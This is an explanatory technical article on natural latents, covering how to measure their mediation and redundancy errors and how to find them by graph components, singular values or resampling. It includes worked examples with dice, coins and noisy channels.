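# Finding natural latents in data: algorithms and computational hardness

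## What is a natural latent, and what counts as finding one?

A natural latent is a variable that accounts for the dependence among several observed variables and can be recovered from any one of them. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring either of two chunks of gas far apart in the same container gives the same temperature, and someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by inspecting the other.

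Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, arrived at the concept through a problem of translation between two agents, Alice and Bob, who might be a human and an AI system, or physicists working before and after a change of theory. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observed variables, X1 and X2, but each explains the link between them with their own hidden variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses to explain the link. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she has this guarantee exactly when her variable is a natural latent. One half of the argument uses the fact that Bob could choose X1 itself as his hidden variable, because once X1 is known, X2 adds no information about it. He could equally choose X2, so Alice's variable must be a function of X1 alone and also a function of X2 alone.

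The theorem takes Alice's variable as given. Someone who has only the observed variables must find it, and we need to define exactly what counts as success before we can ask how hard that is.

### Measuring the errors in bits

With logarithms to base 2, every quantity below comes out in bits.

- Entropy, H(X) = −Σ P(x) log P(x), is the average number of bits it takes to specify the value of X. Conditional entropy, H(Y | X) = H(X, Y) − H(X), is the number still required by someone who has seen X.
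- Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is the saving that one variable brings to the description of the other.
- Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z), is the dependence between X and Y that remains for someone who knows Z.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)], is the penalty for using the distribution Q when the truth is P, and it is zero only when the two coincide.

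A latent Λ over observables X1, ..., Xn is a rule P(Λ | X) for drawing a value of Λ given the observables' values. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Alfred and Jeremy, 2026) uses this definition. It covers even a latent like the bias of a die, which exists before anyone rolls the die, because the posterior distribution of the bias given the rolls is such a rule. Together with the distribution of the rolls, that posterior determines the joint distribution of the bias and the rolls. A search for a latent keeps the distribution of the observables fixed and varies only the rule, which for two binary observables and a binary latent consists of four numbers between 0 and 1.

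The mediation error of a latent Λ over two observables is I(X1; X2 | Λ), the dependence left between them once Λ is known. It equals the KL divergence from the true joint distribution P(X1, X2, Λ) to the product P(Λ) P(X1 | Λ) P(X2 | Λ), under which X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. For more than two observables, the post *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* uses the conditional total correlation, which is the sum of the individual entropies H(Xi | Λ) minus the joint entropy H(X1, ..., Xn | Λ).

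Redundancy has two error measures in the literature, and confusing them causes trouble. In the stochastic form the errors are I(Λ; X2 | X1) and I(Λ; X1 | X2): what one observable would add about Λ for someone who has already seen the other. In the deterministic form they are H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2), the whole of the remaining uncertainty about Λ. The chain rule for entropy connects them:

H(Λ | X1) = I(Λ; X2 | X1) + H(Λ | X1, X2).

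The last term is the latent's own noise, the randomness left in Λ once every observable is known. Adding an independent fair coin flip to any latent leaves its stochastic errors unchanged but raises each deterministic error by one bit. Because this noise can only add to the deterministic errors, a good deterministic natural latent is always a good stochastic one. Whether a good stochastic latent implies that a good deterministic one exists is a much harder question.

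When all the errors are zero, redundancy requires functions f1 and f2 such that f1(X1) always equals f2(X2), and mediation requires X1 and X2 to be independent given that common value. Conversely, Wentworth and Lorell note that if two variables each determine some common quantity and are independent given it, that quantity is an exact natural latent. A reader's comment under Alfred and Jeremy's post gives an example. Let X1 and X2 be strings of 2k random bits whose first k bits always agree and whose other bits are independent. The common first half is then an exact natural latent with k bits of entropy. Such distributions are rare, and nearly all cases of practical interest are approximate.

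### A die of unknown bias

Suppose someone picks a die at random from a large stock of unevenly weighted dice and rolls it 1,000 times. Let X1 be the first 500 rolls and X2 the last 500. The candidate latent is the die's bias, meaning the probabilities of its six faces. Given the bias, the two halves are independent, so the mediation error is zero. Either half gives a decent estimate of the bias, so the redundancy errors should be small.

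Wentworth and Lorell do not quantify this example, but we can do so with a standard approximation. A die's bias has five free parameters, and n rolls give about (5/2) log n bits of information about them, plus a constant. Doubling the number of rolls adds 2.5 bits, so someone who has seen one half of the rolls would learn about 2.5 bits more about the bias from the other half. This is the stochastic redundancy error. If all biases are equally likely initially, the two halves share between 12 and 13 bits in total. With more rolls, the error stays at half a bit per free parameter while the shared information keeps growing. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent in a relative sense, because its error is small compared with the dependence it explains.

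The exact bias does not satisfy the deterministic form of the definition, because it consists of real numbers and no finite number of rolls determines all their digits. The post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* therefore uses the bias "to reasonable precision". Choosing that precision means trading off two errors. With coarse rounding, the two halves almost certainly give the same rounded value, but knowing that value leaves some of the dependence between the halves unexplained. Finer rounding explains more of the dependence but makes the halves more likely to give different values.

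The example also shows why the choice of observables matters. If each of the 1,000 rolls is a separate observable, "recoverable from the observables" can mean two things. Strong redundancy requires that Λ be recoverable from any single observable, while weak redundancy requires only that it be recoverable from all the observables but one, whichever one is left out. One roll gives about half a bit of information about the bias and all 1,000 give nearly 18 bits, so the bias falls short of strong redundancy by about 17 bits. It comes very close to satisfying weak redundancy, because leaving out one roll loses only about 0.004 bits. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* shows that the translation argument yields the weak condition when there are many observables. All the observables but one always form a valid mediator, so a latent that every mediator determines must be recoverable from any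 such set.

Grouping the rolls into halves makes the strong and weak conditions coincide, because with only two observables, "any one" and "all but one" are the same thing. It can also give a tighter error guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell's error bound scales with the number of observables, and they advise grouping many small observables into a few large chunks before applying it. By a rough calculation, for a coarsely rounded bias, the uncertainty left after 999 rolls is only about 30% less than after 500, but a bound that scales with the number of observables multiplies that uncertainty by a thousand without grouping and by two with it. The choice of grouping is arbitrary for dice because the rolls are interchangeable, but in real data, choosing which variables to group is part of the problem.

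### Why two good answers must nearly agree

The central theorem about natural latents concerns two latents that may have nothing to do with each other. Call a latent a mediator if it meets the mediation condition, redundant or not, and a redund if it meets the redundancy condition, whether it mediates or not. Wentworth and Lorell proved that any mediator Λ approximately determines any redund Λ′. If the mediation error of Λ is at most ε_med and the deterministic redundancy errors of Λ′ are at most ε_red, then

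H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2 ε_red.

Their intuition is that the mediator acts like a pipe between X1 and X2. Since X1 and X2 are independent given the mediator, whatever they have in common must have passed through it. The redund is something they have in common, so it must have passed through too, and anyone who knows the mediator can determine the redund.

Wentworth and Lorell carry out the proof with diagrams of conditional independence. For two observables it also fits into two inequalities:

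H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ H(Λ′ | X1) + I(Λ′; X1 | Λ)

I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X2)

The upper line splits the uncertainty about Λ′ into a part that remains once X1 is known and a part that X1 removes. The lower line bounds the second part. X2 determines Λ′ up to an error of H(Λ′ | X2), so apart from that error, X1 can give information about Λ′ only by giving information about X2. Once Λ is known, X1 gives almost no information about X2. Substituting the lower line into the upper gives the theorem, with the two redundancy errors listed separately.

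Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical case. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely beforehand. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The median of the first batch is a good redund: the first batch determines it completely, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all from coins so close to fair that the two medians might differ. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first median. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. The true figure is lower still, around 0.04 bits, because the bias predicts the first batch better than another batch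 of flips can.

A deterministic natural latent is approximately unique because it is both a mediator and a redund. If two of them have all their errors below ε, each leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about the other, so they are the same variable up to relabelling and a small remainder. Two search programs that both succeed must therefore find nearly the same information, even if they start from different guesses or use different methods. Once one succeeds, there is no need to check every other possible latent for a quite different one that is just as good.

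The guarantee weakens as the errors grow. A constant is a mediator with error I(X1; X2), and a copy of X1 is a redund with errors 0 and H(X1 | X2). With these errors, the bound equals H(X1), which is exactly the uncertainty about X1 given only a constant. So the inequality cannot be improved in general, and it is uninformative when the errors are as large as the latent's entropy.

For stochastic latents the agreement is even looser. One natural latent might be the coin's bias together with the result of an unrelated die roll, and another might be the bias together with yesterday's rainfall. Neither is a function of the other. According to *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, the conditions do ensure that a natural latent is a stochastic function of any other valid latent, meaning that someone who holds the other latent can reproduce the natural latent by adding suitable random noise.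 Wentworth and Lorell therefore promised only that one agent's latents can be "faithfully expressed" in terms of the other's in their March 2025 draft, whereas they promise a function in the September version.

### Four tasks under one name

"Finding a natural latent" can refer to four different tasks, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

The easiest task is checking a proposed rule P(Λ | X), which means computing its errors. Given the full joint distribution of the observables, we can form the joint distribution of Λ and the observables and calculate the errors by adding up entropies. The work is proportional to the number of entries in that joint distribution.

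Deciding whether a good latent exists is a different matter, and the question has no content until one fixes a threshold. Alfred and Jeremy point out that a constant and a copy of either observable are available for every distribution. Between them they guarantee a deterministic natural latent whose largest error is at most

min [ I(X1; X2), H(X1 | X2), H(X2 | X1) ].

A latent with error below ε therefore trivially exists whenever ε exceeds this minimum. For example, two flips of a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely, share only 0.08 bits of information, so a constant passes a threshold of 0.1 bits even though it carries no information about the coin. In the example of the half-matching strings, all three quantities equal k bits, yet a latent with no error exists. An interesting threshold is well below what the trivial candidates achieve, and how far below is a matter of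 choice.

Finding a latent means producing the rule itself. A proof that a good latent exists may not show how to build one, and being able to check each candidate quickly helps little if there are too many to check.

The last and most demanding task is to find the best trade-off between the errors. The table illustrates this trade-off with Carol's coin, giving the stochastic errors, in bits, of five candidate latents over her two batches of 1,000 flips. Wentworth and Lorell computed the value 0.058, rounded here to 0.06. The other entries follow from standard approximations to the distribution of the head counts.

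| Candidate latent | Mediation error | Missing after batch 1 alone | Missing after batch 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Median of batch 1 | 2.9 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Share of heads in batch 1, in eight equal bands | 1.2 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Exact number of heads in batch 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.1 |
| The coin's bias | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No row is at least as good as another in every column, so the ranking depends on how one combines the columns. Alfred and Jeremy minimise the sum of the three errors. The bias has the lowest total, 1.0 bit, followed by the eight bands with about 1.6. In the deterministic form, the bias's redundancy errors become infinite and the other four rows keep the same numbers, so the eight bands come first. Someone who cared mainly about redundancy would choose the median, or even the constant. Anyone who claims to have found the best natural latent therefore needs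 to state which errors they use and how they weigh them.

### Three forms of input

The difficulty also depends on what the searcher is given. The most generous input is a table of the probability of every combination of values of the observables, which allows every error to be computed exactly. But the table for n binary observables has 2^n entries, so a method that is fast relative to the size of the table can still be impractically slow relative to the number of observables. The table for Carol's 2,000 flips would be too large to write down. Wentworth and Lorell noticed that only the number of heads in each batch matters, which cut the problem to 1,001 × 1,001 combinations and let a short Python script handle it.

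A parametric model is a short description that determines the table, such as "draw a bias uniformly, then flip the coin 2,000 times". These models often include a mediator, because their author introduced the hidden variable to explain the dependence. We then have to find out whether that variable is redundant and, if it is only partly redundant, which part to keep. The errors are still well defined, but computing them may require summing over more combinations than any computer can process, unless the model has a shortcut like Carol's head counts.

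Samples are the most common input and give the searcher the least information. The searcher sees only draws from the distribution and must estimate every entropy from them. The number of draws is easy to misjudge. Rolling a single die 1,000 times gives one draw of the pair (X1, X2), where X1 and X2 are the two halves of the record, and one draw is not enough to learn how the halves vary together. Estimating that dependence without assuming a model requires many dice, each rolled 1,000 times.

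Checking is still sometimes feasible. The August 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests searching a dataset for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Any one of them can serve as the latent for the remaining pair, because the three mediation errors I(A; B | C), I(A; C | B) and I(B; C | A) are the three stochastic errors of C as a latent over A and B. The post's main proof was later withdrawn, but this test does not rely on it. The test works only when the latent is among the recorded variables. Otherwise, the searcher has to construct the rule P(Λ | X) from the observables.

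## How is a natural latent found when the full probability table is known?

Given the whole table P(x1, x2), a short procedure either finds an exact natural latent or proves that none exists, in time proportional to the size of the table. But the procedure depends entirely on which cells are zero, so a little noise is enough to make it fail.

### The exact method

List the values that X1 and X2 can take, leaving out any with probability zero.

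1. Draw a point for each value of X1 and each value of X2, and draw an edge between x1 and x2 wherever P(x1, x2) is positive.
2. Find the connected components of this graph, meaning the groups of points that one can travel between along edges. Number them, and let Λ be the number of the component that contains x1 and x2.
3. Within each component c, check that X1 and X2 are independent: P(x1, x2) P(c) = P(x1) P(x2) for every x1 and x2 in the component.

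Each edge lies within one component, so X1 alone determines the label, and so does X2 alone. Both redundancy errors are therefore zero for any table. Step 3 tests each component for mediation. If every component passes, the label is an exact natural latent; otherwise, the table has no exact natural latent.

Failure rules out every other latent because of the exact redundancy condition. Under this condition, X2 adds nothing about Λ once X1 is known, so P(Λ | x1, x2) = P(Λ | x1) for every pair that can occur. The same holds with the observables swapped, so P(Λ | x1) = P(Λ | x2) at the two ends of every edge. This step appears in the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post *Natural Latents: The Math*. Since edges connect all the values in a component, those values all give the same distribution over Λ. An exact redund therefore carries no information about the observables beyond the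 component label, although it may contain noise of its own.

The component label is an exact redund, and any exact mediator determines any exact redund. A latent that meets both conditions is an exact mediator, so it determines the component label. Since it carries no further information about the observables, it is the label plus irrelevant noise. If such a latent makes the observables independent, the label alone does too.

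For a table with m rows and n columns, the graph search visits each of the mn cells once, and the independence check visits each cell once more after adding up the rows and columns, so the total time is proportional to mn. The zeros in the table leave only one candidate latent to test.

A table can be mostly zeros and still fail the check. Suppose X1 is the minute shown on one clock, with all 60 equally likely, and X2 is the minute on a second clock, which shows either the same minute or the next one with equal probability. Minute 0 on the first clock connects to minutes 0 and 1 on the second, minute 1 connects to 1 and 2, and so on around the dial, so the whole graph is one connected loop and the label is a constant. The check fails because a constant can't account for the 4.9 bits of information the clocks share.

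The method extends to more observables. For strong redundancy, we draw a point for every value of every observable and join any two values that can occur together. For weak redundancy, each point is a possible combination of values of all the observables, and we join two points if they differ in only one observable, because the remaining observables must determine what there is to know about Λ. With n binary observables, each combination has n neighbours to examine, so the search takes about n steps for each entry in the table.

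### The connection to common information

The information theorists Péter Gács and János Körner reached the same construction in 1973, when they asked how much information two people can extract from correlated observations if they must agree with certainty. Alice sees X1 and Bob sees X2. They cannot communicate, and each writes down a value computed from what they see. The Gács–Körner common information is the largest entropy this value can have if the two always match. The June 2026 post *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* explains that the best they can do is write down the component label, so the common information equals the label's entropy.

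Call the label C. Because each observable determines it, the mutual information splits into two parts:

I(X1; X2) = H(C) + I(X1; X2 | C).

The last term is the label's mediation error. The independence check therefore only requires comparing the common information H(C) with the mutual information I(X1; X2), and an exact natural latent exists if and only if they are equal. For the clocks, H(C) is zero, so the mediation error equals the mutual information, 4.9 bits.

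### How noise defeats the exact method

In a simple example, two observables X1 and X2 each take values 1 to 4. They are either both in {1, 2} or both in {3, 4}, and each of the eight possible pairs has probability 1/8. The graph linking values that can occur together has two components. The observables are independent within each component, and the component label is an exact natural latent with one bit of entropy.

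Now suppose that 2% of the time, something replaces the pair with a uniformly random one. The table becomes:

| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | 0.12375 | 0.12375 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| X1 = 2 | 0.12375 | 0.12375 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| X1 = 3 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.12375 | 0.12375 |
| X1 = 4 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.12375 | 0.12375 |

Every cell is now positive, so the graph has a single component and the method returns a constant. The constant explains none of the dependence, so the mediation error is 0.919 bits.

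A good approximate latent still exists, although the noise prevents the exact method from finding it. Let Λ be the block that contains X1. X1 determines Λ, and X2 depends on X1 only through Λ, so the mediation error and one redundancy error are zero. X1 and X2 fall in different blocks 1% of the time, so the other redundancy error, the uncertainty about Λ given X2, is 0.081 bits.

The same thing happens in any table without zeros, because its graph is connected. Such a table has an exact natural latent only if the observables are independent, and then the latent is a constant. In the comments on *Natural Latents: The Math*, Wentworth gives the example of a gas at equilibrium. If one chunk gives an estimate of 10°C, the probability that another chunk gives 20°C must be close to zero, because otherwise the temperature could not be recovered from either chunk. Useful natural latents need these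 near-zero cells, but the exact method recognises only cells that are exactly zero.

We can also ask how far the block label is from the best possible answer. A July 2026 post, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, derives an identity that holds for any latent over any two observables:

I(Λ; X2 | X1) + I(Λ; X1 | X2) = I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + I(X1; X2 | Λ).

The left side is the sum of the stochastic redundancy errors. For the block label, the right side is 1 − 0.919 + 0 = 0.081, as expected. The identity also implies that the best latent with no mediation error is the one that carries the least information about the observables. Aaron Wyner studied that minimum in 1975, and it is now called the Wyner common information. For two fair bits that sometimes disagree, Wyner's optimal latent is a hidden fair bit, and each observable is an independently corrupted copy of it. In our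 example, each copy is wrong about 0.5% of the time, and the hidden bit carries 0.990 bits of information about the observables. The redundancy errors of any exact mediator therefore sum to at least 0.070 bits, and the simple block label comes close at 0.081. A latent with some mediation error might have smaller redundancy errors.

### A repair using singular values

Ignoring every cell below a small threshold works in the 4×4 example, where the noise cells are about a hundred times smaller than the others, but it can fail in a larger table because small cells add up. For example, two blocks of 1,000 by 1,000 cells have two million cells outside them. If each outside cell has probability 10⁻⁷, together they hold a fifth of the total probability, even though a typical cell inside a block is only four times as large as one outside. We therefore need to measure how much probability crosses between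 groups of values overall.

Singular values provide one. Divide each entry of the table by the square root of the product of its marginals:

M(x1, x2) = P(x1, x2) / √(P(x1) P(x2)).

The largest singular value of this matrix is always 1. The second largest, called the maximal correlation, is the highest possible correlation between a numerical function of X1 and a numerical function of X2. Each later singular value is the highest possible correlation between a further pair of functions that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

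The link with components takes one line of algebra. Let f(X1) and g(X2) have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Their mean squared difference is

E[(f(X1) − g(X2))²] = 2 − 2ρ.

If ρ = 1, f(X1) and g(X2) are always equal, so they take the same value at both ends of every edge and are constant on each component. Conversely, assigning a different number to each component gives functions that always agree. The number of singular values equal to 1 is therefore the number of components. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* credits Hans Witsenhausen (1975) with the result that two observables have a non-constant common variable only if their maximal correlation is 1.

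The remaining singular values can be used to check whether the components pass the independence check. If the observables are independent within a component, that component contributes one singular value of 1, and the rest of its singular values are 0. An exact natural latent therefore exists exactly when every singular value is 0 or 1.

The singular values, unlike the graph, change gradually as noise is added. In the 4×4 example they are 1, 1, 0, 0 before the mixing and 1, 0.98, 0, 0 afterwards. Both functions in the second pair are +1 on values 1 and 2 and −1 on values 3 and 4, so splitting the values by sign recovers the blocks. In general, the searcher computes the singular values, counts those close to 1, and uses the corresponding functions to sort the values of X1 and X2 into that many groups. The searcher then takes the group containing X1 as a candidate latent and computes its three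 errors from the table.

This takes more computation than the graph search but remains practical. A full decomposition of an n × n table takes time proportional to n³. If only the first few singular values matter, repeated multiplication by the matrix can approximate them, and each multiplication takes time proportional to the number of cells.

A standard result in spectral graph theory, Cheeger's inequality, indicates how good a two-way split must be. Treat the table as a graph whose edges have weights P(x1, x2). Choose a set A of values of X1 and a set B of values of X2, and let δ be the probability that exactly one of the two observables falls in its chosen set. This is how often the two observables would disagree about the label. Let v be the smaller of P(A) + P(B) and 2 − P(A) − P(B), which measures the size of the smaller side of the split. If σ is the second singular value, every split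 satisfies

δ / v ≥ (1 − σ) / 2,

and at least one satisfies

δ / v ≤ √(2(1 − σ)).

One can find a split that meets the upper bound by sorting all the values of both observables by their score under the second pair of functions and trying every cut-off.

In the 4×4 example σ = 0.98, so the inequality guarantees a split with δ/v between 0.01 and 0.2. The block split has δ = 0.01 and v = 1, which gives the lowest ratio the inequality allows. But if we knew only that the labels disagree at most 20% of the time, the uncertainty about the label given X2 could be as high as 0.72 bits, so it is better to compute the errors of the actual split than to rely on the bound.

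### Where the spectral method goes wrong

Cheeger's inequality concerns agreement between the observables, so it controls redundancy but doesn't guarantee mediation. It also measures disagreement relative to the size of the smaller group, which may be tiny. Suppose that once in a million draws both observables show an alarm. The rest of the time, X1 is a uniformly random bit and X2 is a copy of it that is wrong 5% of the time. The alarm is a separate component, so it produces a second singular value of exactly 1, while the copied bit produces a singular value of only 0.9. But the alarm carries only 0.00002 bits of shared information, while the copied bit accounts for 0.71 bits, over 30,000 times as much. Ranking features by singular value therefore selects the alarm first, which leaves nearly all the dependence unexplained. The exact method has the same weakness, since it also returns the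 alarm label.

With continuous variables, there may be no clear gap between the singular values. Two Gaussian variables with correlation 0.98 have the same second singular value as the noisy 4×4 table, but the values after it decrease gradually, as 0.98², 0.98³ and so on. Splitting each variable by its sign gives labels that usually agree but leaves most of the dependence unexplained, because the exact size of one variable is also informative about the other. The table below compares the four cases, using the two-way label that the second singular value suggests. All quantities except the singular values are in bits.

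| Distribution | Singular values | Shared information | Mediation error of the label | Uncertainty about the label given X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks, no noise | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two blocks, 2% noise | 1, 0.98, 0, 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Gaussian pair, correlation 0.98 | 1, 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, … | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Rare alarm and copied bit | 1, 1, 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

Using more groups for the Gaussian pair involves the same trade-off as rounding the die's bias more finely, and no exact mediator has small redundancy errors either. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* shows that the errors of any exact mediator for a Gaussian pair sum to at least log(1 + ρ), which is 0.99 bits at a correlation of 0.98, compared with a minimum of 0.07 bits for the noisy 4×4 table. A second singular value near 1 is therefore weak evidence of a natural latent by itself. The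 evidence is much stronger when the singular values drop sharply from near 1 to nearly zero, because little dependence then remains outside the groups.

Carol's coin, with its two batches of 1,000 flips, resembles the Gaussian pair. Its second singular value is 1,000/1,002, or about 0.998, the next is 0.994, and the values stay above one half through the 26th. The spectrum gives no natural number of groups, as expected when the hidden variable is a bias that can take any value between 0 and 1. The first pair of non-constant functions is still useful because each is the rescaled number of heads in a batch. The batches can therefore be divided into bands by their number of heads, but the searcher must choose how many bands to use.

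Nobody appears to have proposed this spectral method for finding natural latents in general probability tables. The closest proposal covers only Gaussian variables. *Introduction*, the first in a 2026 series of posts on Gaussian natural latents, proposes canonical correlation analysis. This method rotates two sets of Gaussian variables into independent pairs, each with its own correlation. Under a fixed mediation budget, the best latent explains the strongly correlated pairs until each has the same residual correlation, and it ignores pairs already below that level. As the budget grows, the latent drops pairs one at a time. This gives an explicit rule for deciding what to keep, which the general spectral method lacks. But *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* notes that Gaussian methods cannot handle distributions that nearly split into separate blocks, which are the ones that have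 a clean discrete label.

### When two agents have slightly different tables

The discussion so far has assumed a single probability table, and Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem likewise assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly on the distribution of the observables. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024), Wentworth gave a counterexample in which they agree only approximately. The KL divergence between their distributions is small, but their natural latents do not carry nearly the same information.

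A communication channel takes an input X1 of a million random bits and produces an output X2 of a million bits. The output equals the input if the channel works, and is random and independent of the input if the channel is broken. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, while Bob assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to it working.

The KL divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction. Alice expects the input and output to match nearly always, and she gives each matching pair about 2⁵⁰ times the probability that Bob does. Bob expects them to match almost never, and he gives each mismatched pair about 2⁵⁰ times the probability that Alice does.

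For Alice, X1 is an excellent natural latent. It mediates exactly, and its only error, about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 or roughly 2⁻³⁰ bits, comes from the tiny chance that the output fails to reveal the input. For Bob, a constant is an excellent natural latent. It satisfies redundancy exactly, and its mediation error is also about 2⁻³⁰ bits. Alice's latent carries a million bits about the observables, while Bob's carries none. With N bits and a mixing probability of 2⁻ᴹ, the errors are about N × 2⁻ᴹ and the divergence is about M bits. By choosing large N and M, with 2ᴹ much larger than N, we can make the errors as small as we like and the difference in content exponentially larger than the divergence.

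*Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* describes the collapse of the component label under 1% noise as essentially the same problem as Wentworth's example. The two are related but affect a search differently. In the 4×4 example, a good latent survived the noise but the exact method missed it, so a better search algorithm can fix the failure. In Wentworth's example, each agent can find a good latent for their own table, but a better algorithm cannot make two different tables have the same latent. All of Alice's singular values after the first are 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ and all of Bob's are 2⁻⁵⁰, so the spectral method would give Alice the input and Bob a constant.

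How serious the result is depends on whether 50 bits counts as a small disagreement. It is small compared with a million bits, but Alice and Bob make almost opposite predictions. Their disagreement would also be short-lived if the channel either always works or is always broken. A single match between input and output would convince Bob that the channel works, because he gives a working channel a chance of 2⁻⁵⁰, whereas a broken one would reproduce the input by luck with probability 2⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Wentworth suggested that KL divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness here, but he was reluctant to abandon it because it fits well with the rest of information theory and with thermodynamics.

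Some readers doubted that natural latents should be robust to such changes. One compared the example to two rival theories of neural activity. A paper reporting a decisive experiment might take few bits to describe yet give researchers reason to replace most of their concepts. Another reader pointed to phase changes, where a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour. These replies weaken the claim that the counterexample reveals a defect in the definition, but they do not restore the guarantee of translation between agents whose distributions differ.

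Wentworth also considered restricting which natural latents an agent may use, and his candidate was a latent made by redrawing each observable from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's versions still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but for any given value of the latent, the agents' predictions about the observables differ by only about 100 bits on average. In July 2024 he added a general bound for this construction, which he called mediocre because it grows with the number of observables. He also suggested defining natural latents relative to a single true distribution of the environment, which both agents try to approximate.

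A reader proposed that a realistic agent would keep separate latents for the working and the broken channel, with a probability for each, instead of looking for one latent over the whole mixture. In this example, the idea can be adapted into a single latent that suits both agents. Let Λ equal the input if the input and output match, and let it be blank if they do not. Given Λ, the observables are independent except for a negligible remainder. Someone who sees one observable is unsure only whether the other matches it. For both Alice and Bob, this gives two redundancy errors of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits each. The latents in Wentworth's post have a total error of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits, roughly ten thousand times as much. A search that minimised total error would therefore rank the shared latent above X1 on Alice's table and above the constant on Bob's.

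The shared latent carries a million bits under Alice's distribution and almost none under Bob's, so Wentworth's result about information content still holds. But both agents can use the same definition, and it remains good at every mixture of working and broken channels because uncertainty about whether the two ends match is at most one bit. An August 2024 follow-up, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, proves more generally that a latent that stays natural as the weights of a mixture change is also natural over each distribution in the mixture. The theorem takes such a latent as given and does not show how to find one.

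## Can a latent be constructed by resampling, without guessing one first?

Wentworth and Lorell proposed a recipe that produces a latent for any distribution, with no initial guess and no search. In *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (June 2024), they redraw every observable at the same time, each from its distribution given all the others, and stack the results into a single latent, X′:

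P(X′ = x′ | X = x) = ∏i P(Xi = x′i | every other observable Xj = xj).

They proved that X′ is nearly as good as the best natural latent, provided that one exists and there are at least three observables.

### How redrawing separates shared information from the rest

We roll a die of unknown bias in three batches of 500 rolls. To get X′1, we draw a bias from the posterior given the 1,000 rolls in batches 2 and 3, then simulate 500 rolls with that bias. We make X′2 and X′3 the same way, drawing a new bias each time.

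The 1,500 new rolls still give a good estimate of the original die's bias. If a face comes up a sixth of the time, its share of a redrawn batch is typically within 2.4 percentage points of the true probability, compared with 1.7 points for an original batch. But the order of the original rolls is lost, because the order in one batch does not depend on the other two. If each observable is a shared part plus private noise, redrawing keeps the shared part and replaces the noise.

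The redraw has to be random so that the noise in X′ blurs the last few digits of the face frequencies. If the latent were instead the exact frequencies of the six faces over all 1,500 rolls, anyone who knew them and had seen batches 1 and 2 could work out the counts in batch 3 by subtraction. Wentworth and Lorell used a version of this example in December 2023 to show that the last few digits of a latent can carry a lot of unwanted information about the observables.

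An earlier post, *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, describes a procedure that repeatedly picks a variable at random and redraws it given the others. In a collection of genomes, for example, we would discard one and redraw it given the rest. The new genome matches the others wherever they all agree, and if 10% of them have a mutation, it has that mutation with a probability of about 10%. Any information that survives many such steps must be highly redundant.

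However, repeating the resampling forever discards too much information. On a finite table, each step changes at most one observable, so only the component label that the graph search finds under weak redundancy is certain to survive. If the table has no zeros, nothing survives in the long run. A single redraw, by contrast, can keep information that is only approximately redundant. In 2023 Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a single redraw of all the observables at once gives a natural latent whenever one exists, and the 2024 post proves a version of this.

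### For X′, redundancy implies mediation

The first of the two theorems in the 2024 post says that we need to check only strong redundancy, because its error limits the mediation error. Write Xrest for all the observables except Xj. Then

I(Xj; Xrest | X′) ≤ I(X′; Xrest | Xj).

The left side is the error of X′ as a mediator between Xj and the other observables, and the right side is its strong redundancy error for Xj.

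The proof needs one substitution. Expand the right side as

H(Xrest | Xj) − H(Xrest | Xj, X′).

X′j is a new draw of Xj given the same Xrest, so the pair (X′j, Xrest) has the same joint distribution as (Xj, Xrest), and we can replace H(Xrest | Xj) with H(Xrest | X′j). Knowing all of X′ leaves no more uncertainty about Xrest than knowing X′j alone, so replacing H(Xrest | X′j) with H(Xrest | X′) cannot raise the total. The result is the left side of the inequality.

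This holds for any distribution and any number of observables. The sum of the bounds for all but one of the observables also limits the total correlation given X′.

### How much worse than the best latent can X′ be?

The second theorem gives X′ what Wentworth and Lorell call competitive optimality. Suppose that some latent Λ over three observables has mediation error ε_med and strong redundancy errors of at most ε_red. Then the strong redundancy errors of X′ are at most

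9 ε_med + 7 ε_red.

By the first theorem, the same number bounds the dependence between each observable and the others given X′. X′ may not offer the best trade-off between mediation and redundancy, but it can't be far worse than a latent that does. If X′ has large errors, every other latent does too.

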